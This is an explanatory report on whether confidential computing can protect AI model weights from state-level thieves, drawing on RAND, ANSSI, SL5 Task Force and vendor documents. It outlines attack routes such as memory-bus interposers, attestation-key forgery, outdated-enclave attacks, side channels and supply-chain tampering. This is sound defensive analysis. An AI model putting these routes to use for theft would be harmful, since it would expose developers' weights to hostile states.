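# Why confidential computing is judged insufficient against state-level theft of AI model weights

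## What confidential computing protects and what a state-level thief can do

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a message on a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data before it can calculate anything, and anyone who controls the machine can usually read it then. Confidential computing moves the calculation into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor whose memory the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers that work this way. NVIDIA has built the feature into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, so AI developers can now run a large model inside a TEE.

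The main worry is theft of the model's weights, the file of numbers that defines the model. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed security and AI experts and found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND also judged that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. The two judgements are compatible because of what the technology does, whom it relies on and what a state can do.

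### Why inference exposes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they hold nearly everything it has learned. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. These take up terabytes of storage. According to figures RAND collected, OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its calculations,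 but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer can neither monitor nor restrict the stolen copy.

Inference means running a trained model on a user's request. The inference code turns the request into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer. This multiplication requires unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would in principle remove that requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands. The weights must therefore be decrypted somewhere every time a model answers. Confidential computing controls where they are decrypted and which software can access them there.

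### From encrypted file to running model

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design assumes a model owner, a cloud provider and a user who do not want to have to trust one another. It uses TEEs whose memory even the operating system's kernel cannot read. The hardware disables debugging tools inside these TEEs, and they can prove to an outsider what code they are running. At each step of loading a model, some person or component must be trustworthy for the rest of the process to work.

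Loading begins well before any server starts, when the model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the result in cloud storage. The storage needs no special protection because a copy is useless without the key, so security at this step depends on the cipher. A patient thief may still steal the encrypted file and keep it in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. The owner then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key service.

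Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the model, so it matters where that service runs. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper, a developer uses the cloud provider's own key service. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy to let himself in, and decrypt them without accessing a TEE. Running the key service on a separate machine prevents the policy edit but is hard to engineer. The key service can also run inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's recommendations as requiring this for the most sensitive models.

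The inference code also exists before the load. It need not be kept secret, but it must contain no secrets, because anyone who obtains the program can extract them. When engineers build the program, they also compute its measurement, a set of hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a single byte of the program changes. The model owner records this measurement as approved. This step requires trusting the people who write the code and whoever runs the machines that compile it. The white paper recommends reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results, so that no single party can secretly alter the program.

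On current Intel and AMD server processors, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, starts the protected machine and can shut it down at any time. But the processor gives the protected machine its own memory encryption key, and the memory controller encrypts everything the processor sends to the memory chips. Anyone relying on this protection must trust that Intel or AMD designed the isolation correctly and shipped sound firmware, the low-level software built into the chip.

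As the virtual machine boots, the hardware measures the code it loads. The inference code then requests an attestation report, which contains these measurements and a fresh public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. The hardware signs the report with its attestation key, a secret key that the chip vendor has certified. A chain of certificates links the signature to the vendor's root certificate. This process again depends on trusting the vendor, here to protect the keys, because a thief who could sign such reports could pass off any computer as a genuine TEE.

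The key service checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the vendor, and compares the measurements with the approved list. If everything matches, it releases the data key by encrypting it with the fresh public key from the report and sending it back. The untrusted host carries this message but cannot decrypt it. The model owner is trusting the checking code and the upkeep of the list. An owner who forgets to remove an old version of the inference code from the list is exposed to what the white paper calls a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The intruder starts the outdated version, lets it pass attestation and collect the key, and then breaks into it through a known flaw.

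Once the inference code has the key, it copies the encrypted weights into the TEE, decrypts them, and starts answering requests. Attestation verifies which code received the key, but not whether that code is secure. The code could still leak the weights through a bug in how it reads user input, or through a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system or in a machine-learning library such as PyTorch.

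The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. Here it includes the processor, its firmware, the key service, the inference code and everything that code depends on. Its root of trust is the hardware and vendor keys that every later check depends on and that nothing else checks. Confidential computing's main achievement is to remove the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the storage, the network and the cloud provider's staff from the trusted computing base.

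### How the GPU joins the arrangement

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, which are separate from the processor that decrypts the weights. The weights therefore have to cross PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a server, where someone who controls the host could intercept them.

NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA publishes little about the internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, driver code and experiments on a Hopper-generation H100 GPU attached to an AMD server. They found that NVIDIA's driver, running inside the protected virtual machine, opens a session with the GPU System Processor, a small controller on the GPU that starts the chip and manages its resources. The driver and the controller establish a master secret and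 derive from it 44 separate keys for the different channels between them. To send data such as the weights to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it again under one of these keys and places it in a buffer that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and writes it into a protected region of its own memory.

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The GPU protects them by blocking access, whereas the Intel or AMD processor encrypts the data in its memory. Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by reading, from the host, the whole 16-megabyte address range through which software controls the GPU. With protection on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and they asked NVIDIA to explain what those locations are for. The finding exposes no weights, but it shows that outsiders have to trust much of the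 design without being able to check it.

The GPU also has to prove that it is genuine. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurements. Software in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA server whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which covers its current Blackwell GPUs, describes an online service that checks the GPU's report and the Intel or AMD evidence together, after which the model owner can release the decryption keys. A model owner who uses that service trusts NVIDIA as manufacturer, certificate authority, firmware author and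 examiner of the evidence.

Adding the GPU thus means trusting a second vendor as well as the first. The virtual machine holds the decrypted weights before the GPU does and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checking still rely on the TEE in the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the key service releases the key only to the accelerator, and the main processor passes along encrypted data it cannot read. That would shrink the trusted computing base considerably.

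The largest models need many GPUs at once, so there are more links to encrypt. Blackwell servers encrypt the traffic among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reported. Speed is largely no longer an obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with protection on and off, using one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. Protection reduced inference throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent when the system was well configured, and by 30 to 40 per cent when the software was badly configured. NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300 show losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load.

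### The attackers its designers had in mind

The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that defines the term, aims only to make reading the contents of a trusted execution environment (TEE) so hard that trying is no longer "economically or logically viable" for anyone who owns, operates or has hacked the machine.

Three kinds of intruder fit that description. The first is another customer of the same cloud, who rents a virtual machine on the same server and breaks out of it into the hypervisor, but can read only encrypted memory from there. The second is a hacker who has taken over the host system and can replace the inference code with a version that copies out the weights. The replacement changes the measurement, so the key service does not release the key. The third is a curious or bribed administrator at the cloud provider, who can dump the server's memory or record the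 traffic to the GPU but gets only ciphertext.

The design of GPU confidential computing already assumes a powerful adversary. According to Gu and colleagues, this adversary may control the boot firmware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor, tamper with traffic on the PCIe link, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove the GPU from its slot. The adversary can also stop the service at any time, because the design does not guarantee availability. Vendors do not undertake to resist more sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

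The consortium's phrase contains the word "economically", though, and what counts as economical depends on who is paying.

### The state-level attacker

RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them in full. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and $1,000. OC3 covers a criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also covers a disgruntled employee, who has less money but is already inside the organization. States appear at OC4, with about 100 specialists working for a year on up to $10 million. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of that size every year.

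OC5 refers to top-priority operations, and even the most capable states mount only a handful of them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies, plans for attacks at this level. The group's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and using infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. From here on, "state-level attacker" means an attacker with these capabilities. The task force thinks an AI company might become a target of such an operation as it comes close to automating AI research, when a stolen model could speed up the thief's own progress.

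A state has advantages over a criminal gang beyond a larger budget. It can hold a flaw in widely used software in reserve and use it against many targets, so each additional operation takes far fewer resources than finding the flaw did. It can give its people legal cover and intercept communications at the network operator. It can also combine hacking with older methods. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at model weights includes bribing or blackmailing staff, placing a recruit in the company, corrupting a supplier and breaking into the building. RAND rated eight of the 38 as probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record is a poor guide to how often states succeed.

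RAND matched a security level to each category of attacker. It describes an SL4 system as one that can likely thwart most OC4 operations, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Confidential computing first appears among RAND's measures at SL4, along with hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system, stricter control of staff, and a requirement for four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND wrote that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029.

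These levels are informed estimates, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for SL3, two levels below the top, would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Confidential computing is designed to stop attackers who try to break into the TEE from outside. A state-level attacker can attempt this with better tools, but it can also target the people and components that the model owner has to trust: the vendor that certifies the attestation keys, the factories and shippers that handle the hardware before it reaches the data centre, the staff with physical access to the servers, and the inference code to which the key service releases the key by design.

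## The case that confidential computing is not enough

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. ANSSI wrote the paper for companies that rent cloud servers, but its verdict ought to worry a developer with valuable weights more than an ordinary cloud customer. The 1,000-person operation that the SL5 Task Force plans for is a far stronger opponent than one hostile administrator, and a state can also try to recruit such an administrator.

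ANSSI credits confidential computing with "significant defence-in-depth" and advises cloud customers to switch it on where they can. But it objects to relying on the technology when the operator of the machines may be hostile.

### ANSSI's four attackers

ANSSI tells users to decide first whom they are defending against, and it sorts attackers by the access they have.

ANSSI thinks ordinary virtual machines should already separate customers who share a server. It recommends protected virtual machines as an extra layer because they make flaws in that separation harder to exploit.

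An administrator who controls the host can create and stop virtual machines, change them before they start, and read or write their memory while they run. Confidential computing is sold mainly as a way to stop him, and ANSSI knows of no other hardware protection on the market designed to do this. The protection works only if the attestation report covers all the code running inside the TEE, which ANSSI found impossible to achieve on rented virtual machines. The cloud provider supplies the firmware that boots the protected machine, often without letting the customer review it. The host can add memory pages after start-up that no measurement reflects. The chain of boot checks usually stops once the operating system's kernel has loaded, before the customer's application starts. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to put his own code inside the TEE, where it can read the secrets.

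The customer also has to harden the protected software against the machine it runs on. Programmers write operating systems assuming that the underlying hardware works correctly, but inside a TEE a hostile hypervisor may be imitating that hardware. ANSSI cites attacks in which the hypervisor diverts the protected program by injecting unexpected interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current task. In other attacks, the attacker runs a TEE one instruction at a time and looks for patterns that reveal secrets. Researchers have regularly bypassed TEE protections in the ten years since they appeared, and ANSSI concludes that nobody should fully trust them.

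Results published since then support that conclusion. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD processors, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*). AMD has issued patches for three generations of processor. Fabricked is stronger evidence than most laboratory attacks because AMD designed the protection to stop a malicious host. A state that had found the flaw on its own could have used it until the patches arrived.

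Also in April 2026, Intel responded to research from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google. The researchers had shown that a malicious host could infer data from Intel's protected virtual machines through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing and the behaviour of the processor's cache. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidance when they write the software inside the TEE, which leaves the work to the customer.

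Some of ANSSI's objections have less force for a large AI company that runs its own servers, because it can choose the boot firmware and check every stage up to the inference code. ANSSI says customers with the expertise can already do this on bare-metal machines, which are whole servers without a provider's software on them. But owning the machines does not rule out attacks from the host, because an intruder who takes over the developer's hypervisor can do what a malicious cloud provider could.

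An attacker with physical access to a server can read and write its memory, tap the connections between its components and, with enough skill, extract secrets from the TEE itself. ANSSI points out that cloud providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on one's own premises, although chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It advises anyone who fears targeted attacks by a provider to move to a trusted provider or to use dedicated hardware in a physically controlled location. Confidential computing can then add protection on that hardware.

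The last group contains the manufacturer and everyone in its supply chain who could copy the private keys stored in the chips. ANSSI also includes any attacker with "very high power to coerce suppliers", a description that fits a state. Confidential computing depends on the vendor's hardware and firmware being sound, so ANSSI classes supply-chain attackers, "including state-level ones", as outside the technology's scope. Changing operator does not help here, since the new operator may buy the same chips. ANSSI says only that anyone handling highly sensitive data must consider the whole hardware and software supply chain.

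ANSSI's advice to find a trusted operator also has a limit when the thief is a state, because an honest operator may still employ someone who works for an intelligence service. For an AI developer, following this advice means relying less on the chip and more on staff vetting and physical guards.

### What the vendors exclude

The vendors' own documents mostly support ANSSI's assessment. AMD (2020) treats the hypervisor, the host's boot firmware, device drivers and other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together, but treats its own chip, including the built-in security processor, as "fully trusted". AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine because, it says, they are very complex and need significant local access and resources. That is reasonable for a product meant to stop dishonest cloud staff, but a state-level attacker has the resources and can try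 to gain the access.

AMD still relied on this threat model in October 2025, when academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to record or alter what passes between them. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its earlier exclusion of such attacks. Google, which reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX, describes a threat model for software attackers much like AMD's, in which the host and other tenants are the adversaries.

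NVIDIA's documents are less consistent about physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic" physical attacks in its scope and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes no such distinction and lists physical attack among the things the company does not protect against, along with side channels, vulnerable inference code and a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

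| Attacker | Intel (TDX) | AMD (SEV-SNP) | NVIDIA (Hopper and Blackwell GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Covers | Covers, except some side channels | Covers, except side channels |
| Administrator | Covers, but leaves some side channels to the customer's software | Covers, except some side channels | Covers, except side channels and a compromised key-release administrator |
| Physical attacker | Excludes interposers on the memory bus | Excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine; covers offline analysis of memory chips | Covers "basic" attacks in one document; excludes all physical attacks in another |
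| Manufacturer or supply chain | Excludes, according to ANSSI | Excludes, by treating AMD's own chip as trusted | Lists as neither covered nor excluded |

NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD to meet one of its security goals. Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that interposers on the PCIe link and on DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe traffic itself, but the DDR memory belongs to the Intel or AMD processor, so they leave its protection to those vendors. Both vendors exclude memory interposers from the attacks they aim to stop. Weights that pass through the protected virtual machine on their way to the GPU are therefore exposed to interposers on the DDR memory.

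When a vendor excludes an attack from its threat model, it does not promise protection, but the product may still resist the attack to some degree. AMD issued a fix for a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access, even though it considered the flaw outside its threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Intel (2026) describes an optional mode on some chips that stores a short authentication code with each line of memory, so that the processor can detect changes to data on the memory bus. This mode does not detect an attacker who only records the encrypted traffic. The exclusions still matter to buyers, who have no assurance that the vendor will fix a flaw outside its threat model.

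### What current accelerators lack

The SL5 Task Force asked what an AI accelerator would need to protect weights from a state-level attacker, and in March 2026 it found that commercial products did not meet those requirements.

One gap is that Blackwell depends on a TEE in the main processor. SecurityWeek reported that the TEE.fail researchers used this dependence on the Intel or AMD processor to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Thiergart and colleagues would require the accelerator to control access to its own memory in a way the host could not override, even with full administrative privileges. They would also require it to check the signature on every program it runs, including the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations.

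Physical attack is another gap. The draft standard calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, possibly including circuits that erase the data when they detect an intrusion. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, though the white paper they cite for NVIDIA, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, excludes only sophisticated ones. The difference hardly matters at SL5, where the attacker can be expected to use sophisticated methods.

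The task force also wants chip makers to guard against tampering throughout design and manufacture, because such tampering can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. It found that current products have no defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to leak the weights.

Confidential computing could be designed without these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. But new hardware security features take years to develop, and the task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for its 2028 or 2029 target. Contributors to the draft include Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, and OpenAI's security chief, though the task force cautions that contributors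 do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

### The argument and what it has to prove

Together, these objections make an argument with three premises:

1. The protection of the weights rests on a few roots of trust, which many machines share.
2. A state-level attacker has several separate ways to reach those roots or to go round them.
3. Success by any one of these ways is enough to expose the weights.

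It follows that confidential computing, used by itself, cannot be relied on to keep weights from a state-level attacker.

The first premise is the best supported. Each chip has its own attestation key, but the certificates for all of a vendor's chips lead back to that vendor. Outsiders can do little to check the vendor's work. ANSSI found that no confidential computing platform from AMD, Arm or Intel had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for testing security products, and that the scheme had no profile for this use. NVIDIA's design is even harder to examine because, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source part of the system is the driver module that runs in the operating system's kernel.

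The other two premises work together, because an attacker with several routes needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four independent routes each have a one-in-five chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, about 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59 per cent. If each route has a one-in-twenty chance, the total is still about 19 per cent. The routes may not be independent, since the same guards or staff vetting could stop more than one of them. In that case the total is lower, but it cannot fall below the chance of the best single route. The sceptic therefore has to show only that there is one good route, not that all four work.

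The sceptic must prove something different for each route. For the vendor's keys, the sceptic must show that a state can copy a signing key or compel its use, and that a forged report will then cause the key service to release the data key. The danger depends on which key the state gets. ANSSI notes that the report contains an identifier for the individual chip, so a thief with one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, and the model owner can refuse chips it does not recognise. A thief who can sign as the vendor can impersonate any chip. In both cases, the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted weights.

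To steal weights through the supply chain, a state must alter a chip or server before it is installed, without inspection or attestation revealing the change. The altered machine must then handle the weights and have a way to pass them on. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect meaningful modification during shipping. Those checks would help against someone who intercepts a delivery, but less against someone inside the factory, who can make the change before the vendor provisions the keys and records those checks depend on.

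A physical attacker has to bring equipment to a running server, leave it in place for long enough, and extract a key or the weights themselves. The vendors' exclusions show that the chip may not stop this attacker, but whether he could get past the guards of a well-run data centre remains an open question.

An attacker may be able to steal the weights through the inference code without breaking the roots of trust. Even if the chip is genuine, the keys are safe and the attestation report is true, the approved program may have a flaw or permit a composition attack. NVIDIA and ANSSI both concede that confidential computing does not protect a vulnerable program running inside it, but the sceptic still has to show that an attacker can reach such a flaw from outside the TEE and use it to extract the weights.

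The third premise, that one success is enough, holds only if the TEE is the only defense protecting the weights. If a developer also limits how much data can leave the building, for example, a thief who breaks the TEE must still defeat that limit. The argument therefore counts against relying on confidential computing alone, but not against using it alongside other defenses.

### Where other experts stand

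HD Moore, a security researcher who founded runZero, is harsher than ANSSI about how vendors sell confidential computing. In Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), he says its features keep getting broken while vendors go on selling them for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. He adds that customers find it hard to know what they are getting, and that those who run the hardware on their own premises may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope. His criticism concerns servers that strangers can reach, so it applies less directly to a guarded AI data centre.

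Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more favourable. In its May 2025 technology brief, *Confidential computing*, the agency agrees that users must trust the hardware vendor. It judges that collusion between a cloud provider and a chip vendor to read a customer's data would be "extremely difficult to carry out in practice, let alone keep secret". It regards side channels as the most relevant threat, but considers many of the known attacks still theoretical.

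The Swiss brief's assessment of the technical risk is weaker because it predates both TEE.fail and Fabricked. Its point about collusion holds up better, since a vendor caught helping to spy on its customers would stand to lose a great deal. But the NCSC considers only two companies that choose to conspire. The argument about state-level theft depends on cases it does not discuss, such as a government that orders a vendor to cooperate or an intelligence service that secretly steals the vendor's keys.

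The two agencies differ most on the cloud provider's role. The NCSC reasons that a provider with no way into the TEE bears no responsibility if someone compromises the data. ANSSI tells customers not to use a provider they distrust, whatever protection the hardware offers. The agencies are much closer on whether to use the technology at all. ANSSI considers it a net benefit in most cases, and the NCSC wants it adopted for security-critical applications wherever possible and affordable.

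## The case that it is a necessary layer

Supporters of confidential computing concede most of what ANSSI says about its weaknesses, but reply that without it, a developer serving a model over the internet must keep readable weights in its servers' memory. Anyone who takes over a server can then copy the weights without stealing a vendor key, altering a chip or visiting the data centre. States have many ways to take over a server, so supporters conclude that a serious defence has to include confidential computing, whatever else it needs.

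### What RAND's experts agreed on

The view that confidential computing is a necessary layer goes back to RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 people: six national security officials who specialise in information security, six industry security experts, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The interviewees disagreed sharply about some measures, such as how far to cut the number of employees with access to the weights. But many independently brought up confidential computing, and others agreed. The only other point with comparable support was the need for modern, well-run security infrastructure.

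Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked at AI companies, most of which would buy the technology rather than sell it, so commercial interest does not easily explain the consensus. But RAND found that the experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which contribute most to security. Their consensus is therefore good evidence for including confidential computing, but weak evidence of how much protection it adds.

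RAND placed confidential computing in SL4 because that level has to stop a state attacker, which can keep unknown software flaws in reserve. RAND therefore no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points of an SL4 system, where the hardware itself has to enforce the security rules.

At SL5, RAND takes the same idea further, addressing the weaknesses of today's confidential computing with a stronger version of it. One of its two options for storing weights is a device modelled on a hardware security module (HSM), the sealed unit in which certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys. The weights would exist only inside the device's TEE, and the hardware would allow inference and fine-tuning but have no way to output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, though someone would first have to develop such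 a device for AI.

### RAND's three conditions in 2026

RAND attached three conditions to its recommendation. The TEE must include protection against physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. The TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code, and that code may output only the model's response.

Current products do not meet the condition on physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs had no such protection, and Intel and AMD, whose processors handle the weights first, still exclude interposers on the memory bus from the attacks they defend against. This falls short of the industry's own description of the technology. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists bus monitoring among the basic physical attacks in scope and excludes only those that need long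 or invasive access to the hardware.

A developer can meet the condition on keys, but the usual design does not. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) described that design in its response to the UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026). The model owner keeps the keys in an HSM and releases them to a TEE that passes attestation, so a copy of the key always exists outside the TEE. The consortium mentions generating keys inside the TEE as an alternative.

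Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain why that alternative is difficult. Some protected virtual machines have neither permanent storage nor a reproducible source of secret random numbers, so a key service running inside one would lose its keys when it restarted. Engineers can avoid this by never shutting the service down and holding the keys in its encrypted memory, but that adds other complications. Also, if the developer trained the model outside a TEE, readable copies of the weights exist until someone destroys them. Training inside a TEE would avoid this, but according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and Blackwell GPUs are only beginning to.

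The hardware helps meet the third condition, because attestation lets the owner release the key only to approved code. The consortium also points to Confidential Containers, an open-source project whose virtual machine image runs only a fixed set of programs. Auditing the approved code is harder. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software, and thought a developer would have to either put a very large effort into securing them or build its own replacement.

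RAND's experts endorsed a version of confidential computing that is not yet for sale. A developer can meet the conditions on keys and code through its own engineering, but it has to use guards and locks to make up for the physical protection that the chips lack.

Many AI chips do not offer even the current version of confidential computing, and elsiejang1 concluded from public documentation that only NVIDIA's GPUs had it built into the accelerator. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs did not, although AMD's can connect to a trusted execution environment in the main processor. Anthropic uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI has agreed to buy from AMD and Broadcom as well as NVIDIA. A developer can keep its most sensitive weights on chips that support confidential computing, but this becomes harder as it adds chips that don't.

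### The case from its users and sellers

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said the agreement about confidential computing had surprised his team (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, 80,000 Hours podcast). He urged NVIDIA to improve its support for the technology and AI companies to make deploying it a priority.

Nevo warned against treating confidential computing as a "silver bullet". It does not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, or from reconstructing parts of the model through chosen queries. He also named physical attacks, the hardware supply chain and side channels as weaknesses, more than a year before ANSSI did. He thought the technology suitable for SL4 but insufficient against some attackers.

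His warning was justified. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later security guide, repeats without comment a claim by the digital-asset company Vaultody that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but the TEE.fail researchers showed that they are not.

In their design, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker already controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the TEE. If the design holds, an ordinary breach of the servers gives the thief only encrypted files. For the most dangerous models, they suggest keeping the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the company that made the model cannot read them.

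A company might want to prevent its own employees from reading its model weights because any of them could leak a copy. In 2024, Nevo said in an interview, hundreds of employees could read the weights even at the developers he thought most serious about security. Suppose only 50 people have access, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A state could try to bribe or blackmail any of the 50. When approved code handles inference inside a TEE and the decryption key never leaves it, nobody needs read access to keep the service running. Some researchers may still need read access for their experiments, and confidential computing for inference does not protect the copies they use.

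The RAND report and the white paper are not fully independent, because Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND report and the white paper builds on RAND's conditions. But Anthropic has its own weights to protect, so it has a reason to care whether the design works.

The Confidential Computing Consortium has a more obvious interest, since its members include the hardware vendors and cloud providers that sell the technology. Its UK submission describes a "trust gap" between the model owner and whoever runs the servers. Contracts and certifications may forbid a cloud provider's administrators from looking at the weights, but the owner cannot check that they obey. The consortium also says that extracting a model through its public interface is simple but slow, whereas dumping a server's memory yields a perfect copy.

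The Confidential Computing Consortium says in *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards agency on the security of AI agents, that ordinary encryption of stored models often protects less than it appears to. The software that runs the model needs the decryption key, and developers often leave the key in readable form in the application's files. A thief who copies those files along with the encrypted weights can decrypt the weights. Releasing the key after attestation closes this gap, because the files no longer contain the key.

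Both submissions acknowledge limits to the technology, although doing so does not help the consortium's members sell it. The consortium told the US agency that TEEs do not provide "blanket protection against physical attacks", and told the UK government that developers must also monitor inference and limit the rate of requests. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor works at NVIDIA, likewise calls the technology a strategic imperative but not a single, all-purpose control. These concessions bring the vendors' position close to Nevo's.

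### Why a state would use the cheaper routes

A state capable of an elaborate attack will still prefer a simpler one that works, because the elaborate attack ties up specialists and secret techniques that the state could use elsewhere. RAND points out that using an undisclosed software flaw risks revealing it. If the vendor then fixes the flaw, the state can no longer use it in other operations.

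Taking over a server costs little for a state that already has such flaws in reserve. RAND warns that estimates of an attack's full cost can mislead because such a state has already paid most of it. Nevo gave China as an example of how a state builds up a reserve. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the software flaws they find to the government, which, he said, passes them to its hacking units. A capable attacker can also get a steady supply of flaws by breaking into the channels researchers use to report them to software makers.

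According to Nevo, hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service carried out the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, by hiding a backdoor in a software company's updates. 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then chose more than 200 of them as targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access. Intruders with similar control over a developer's inference servers could wait until the model was running and copy its weights from memory. Confidential computing would keep that memory encrypted, so they would have to find another way to get the weights.

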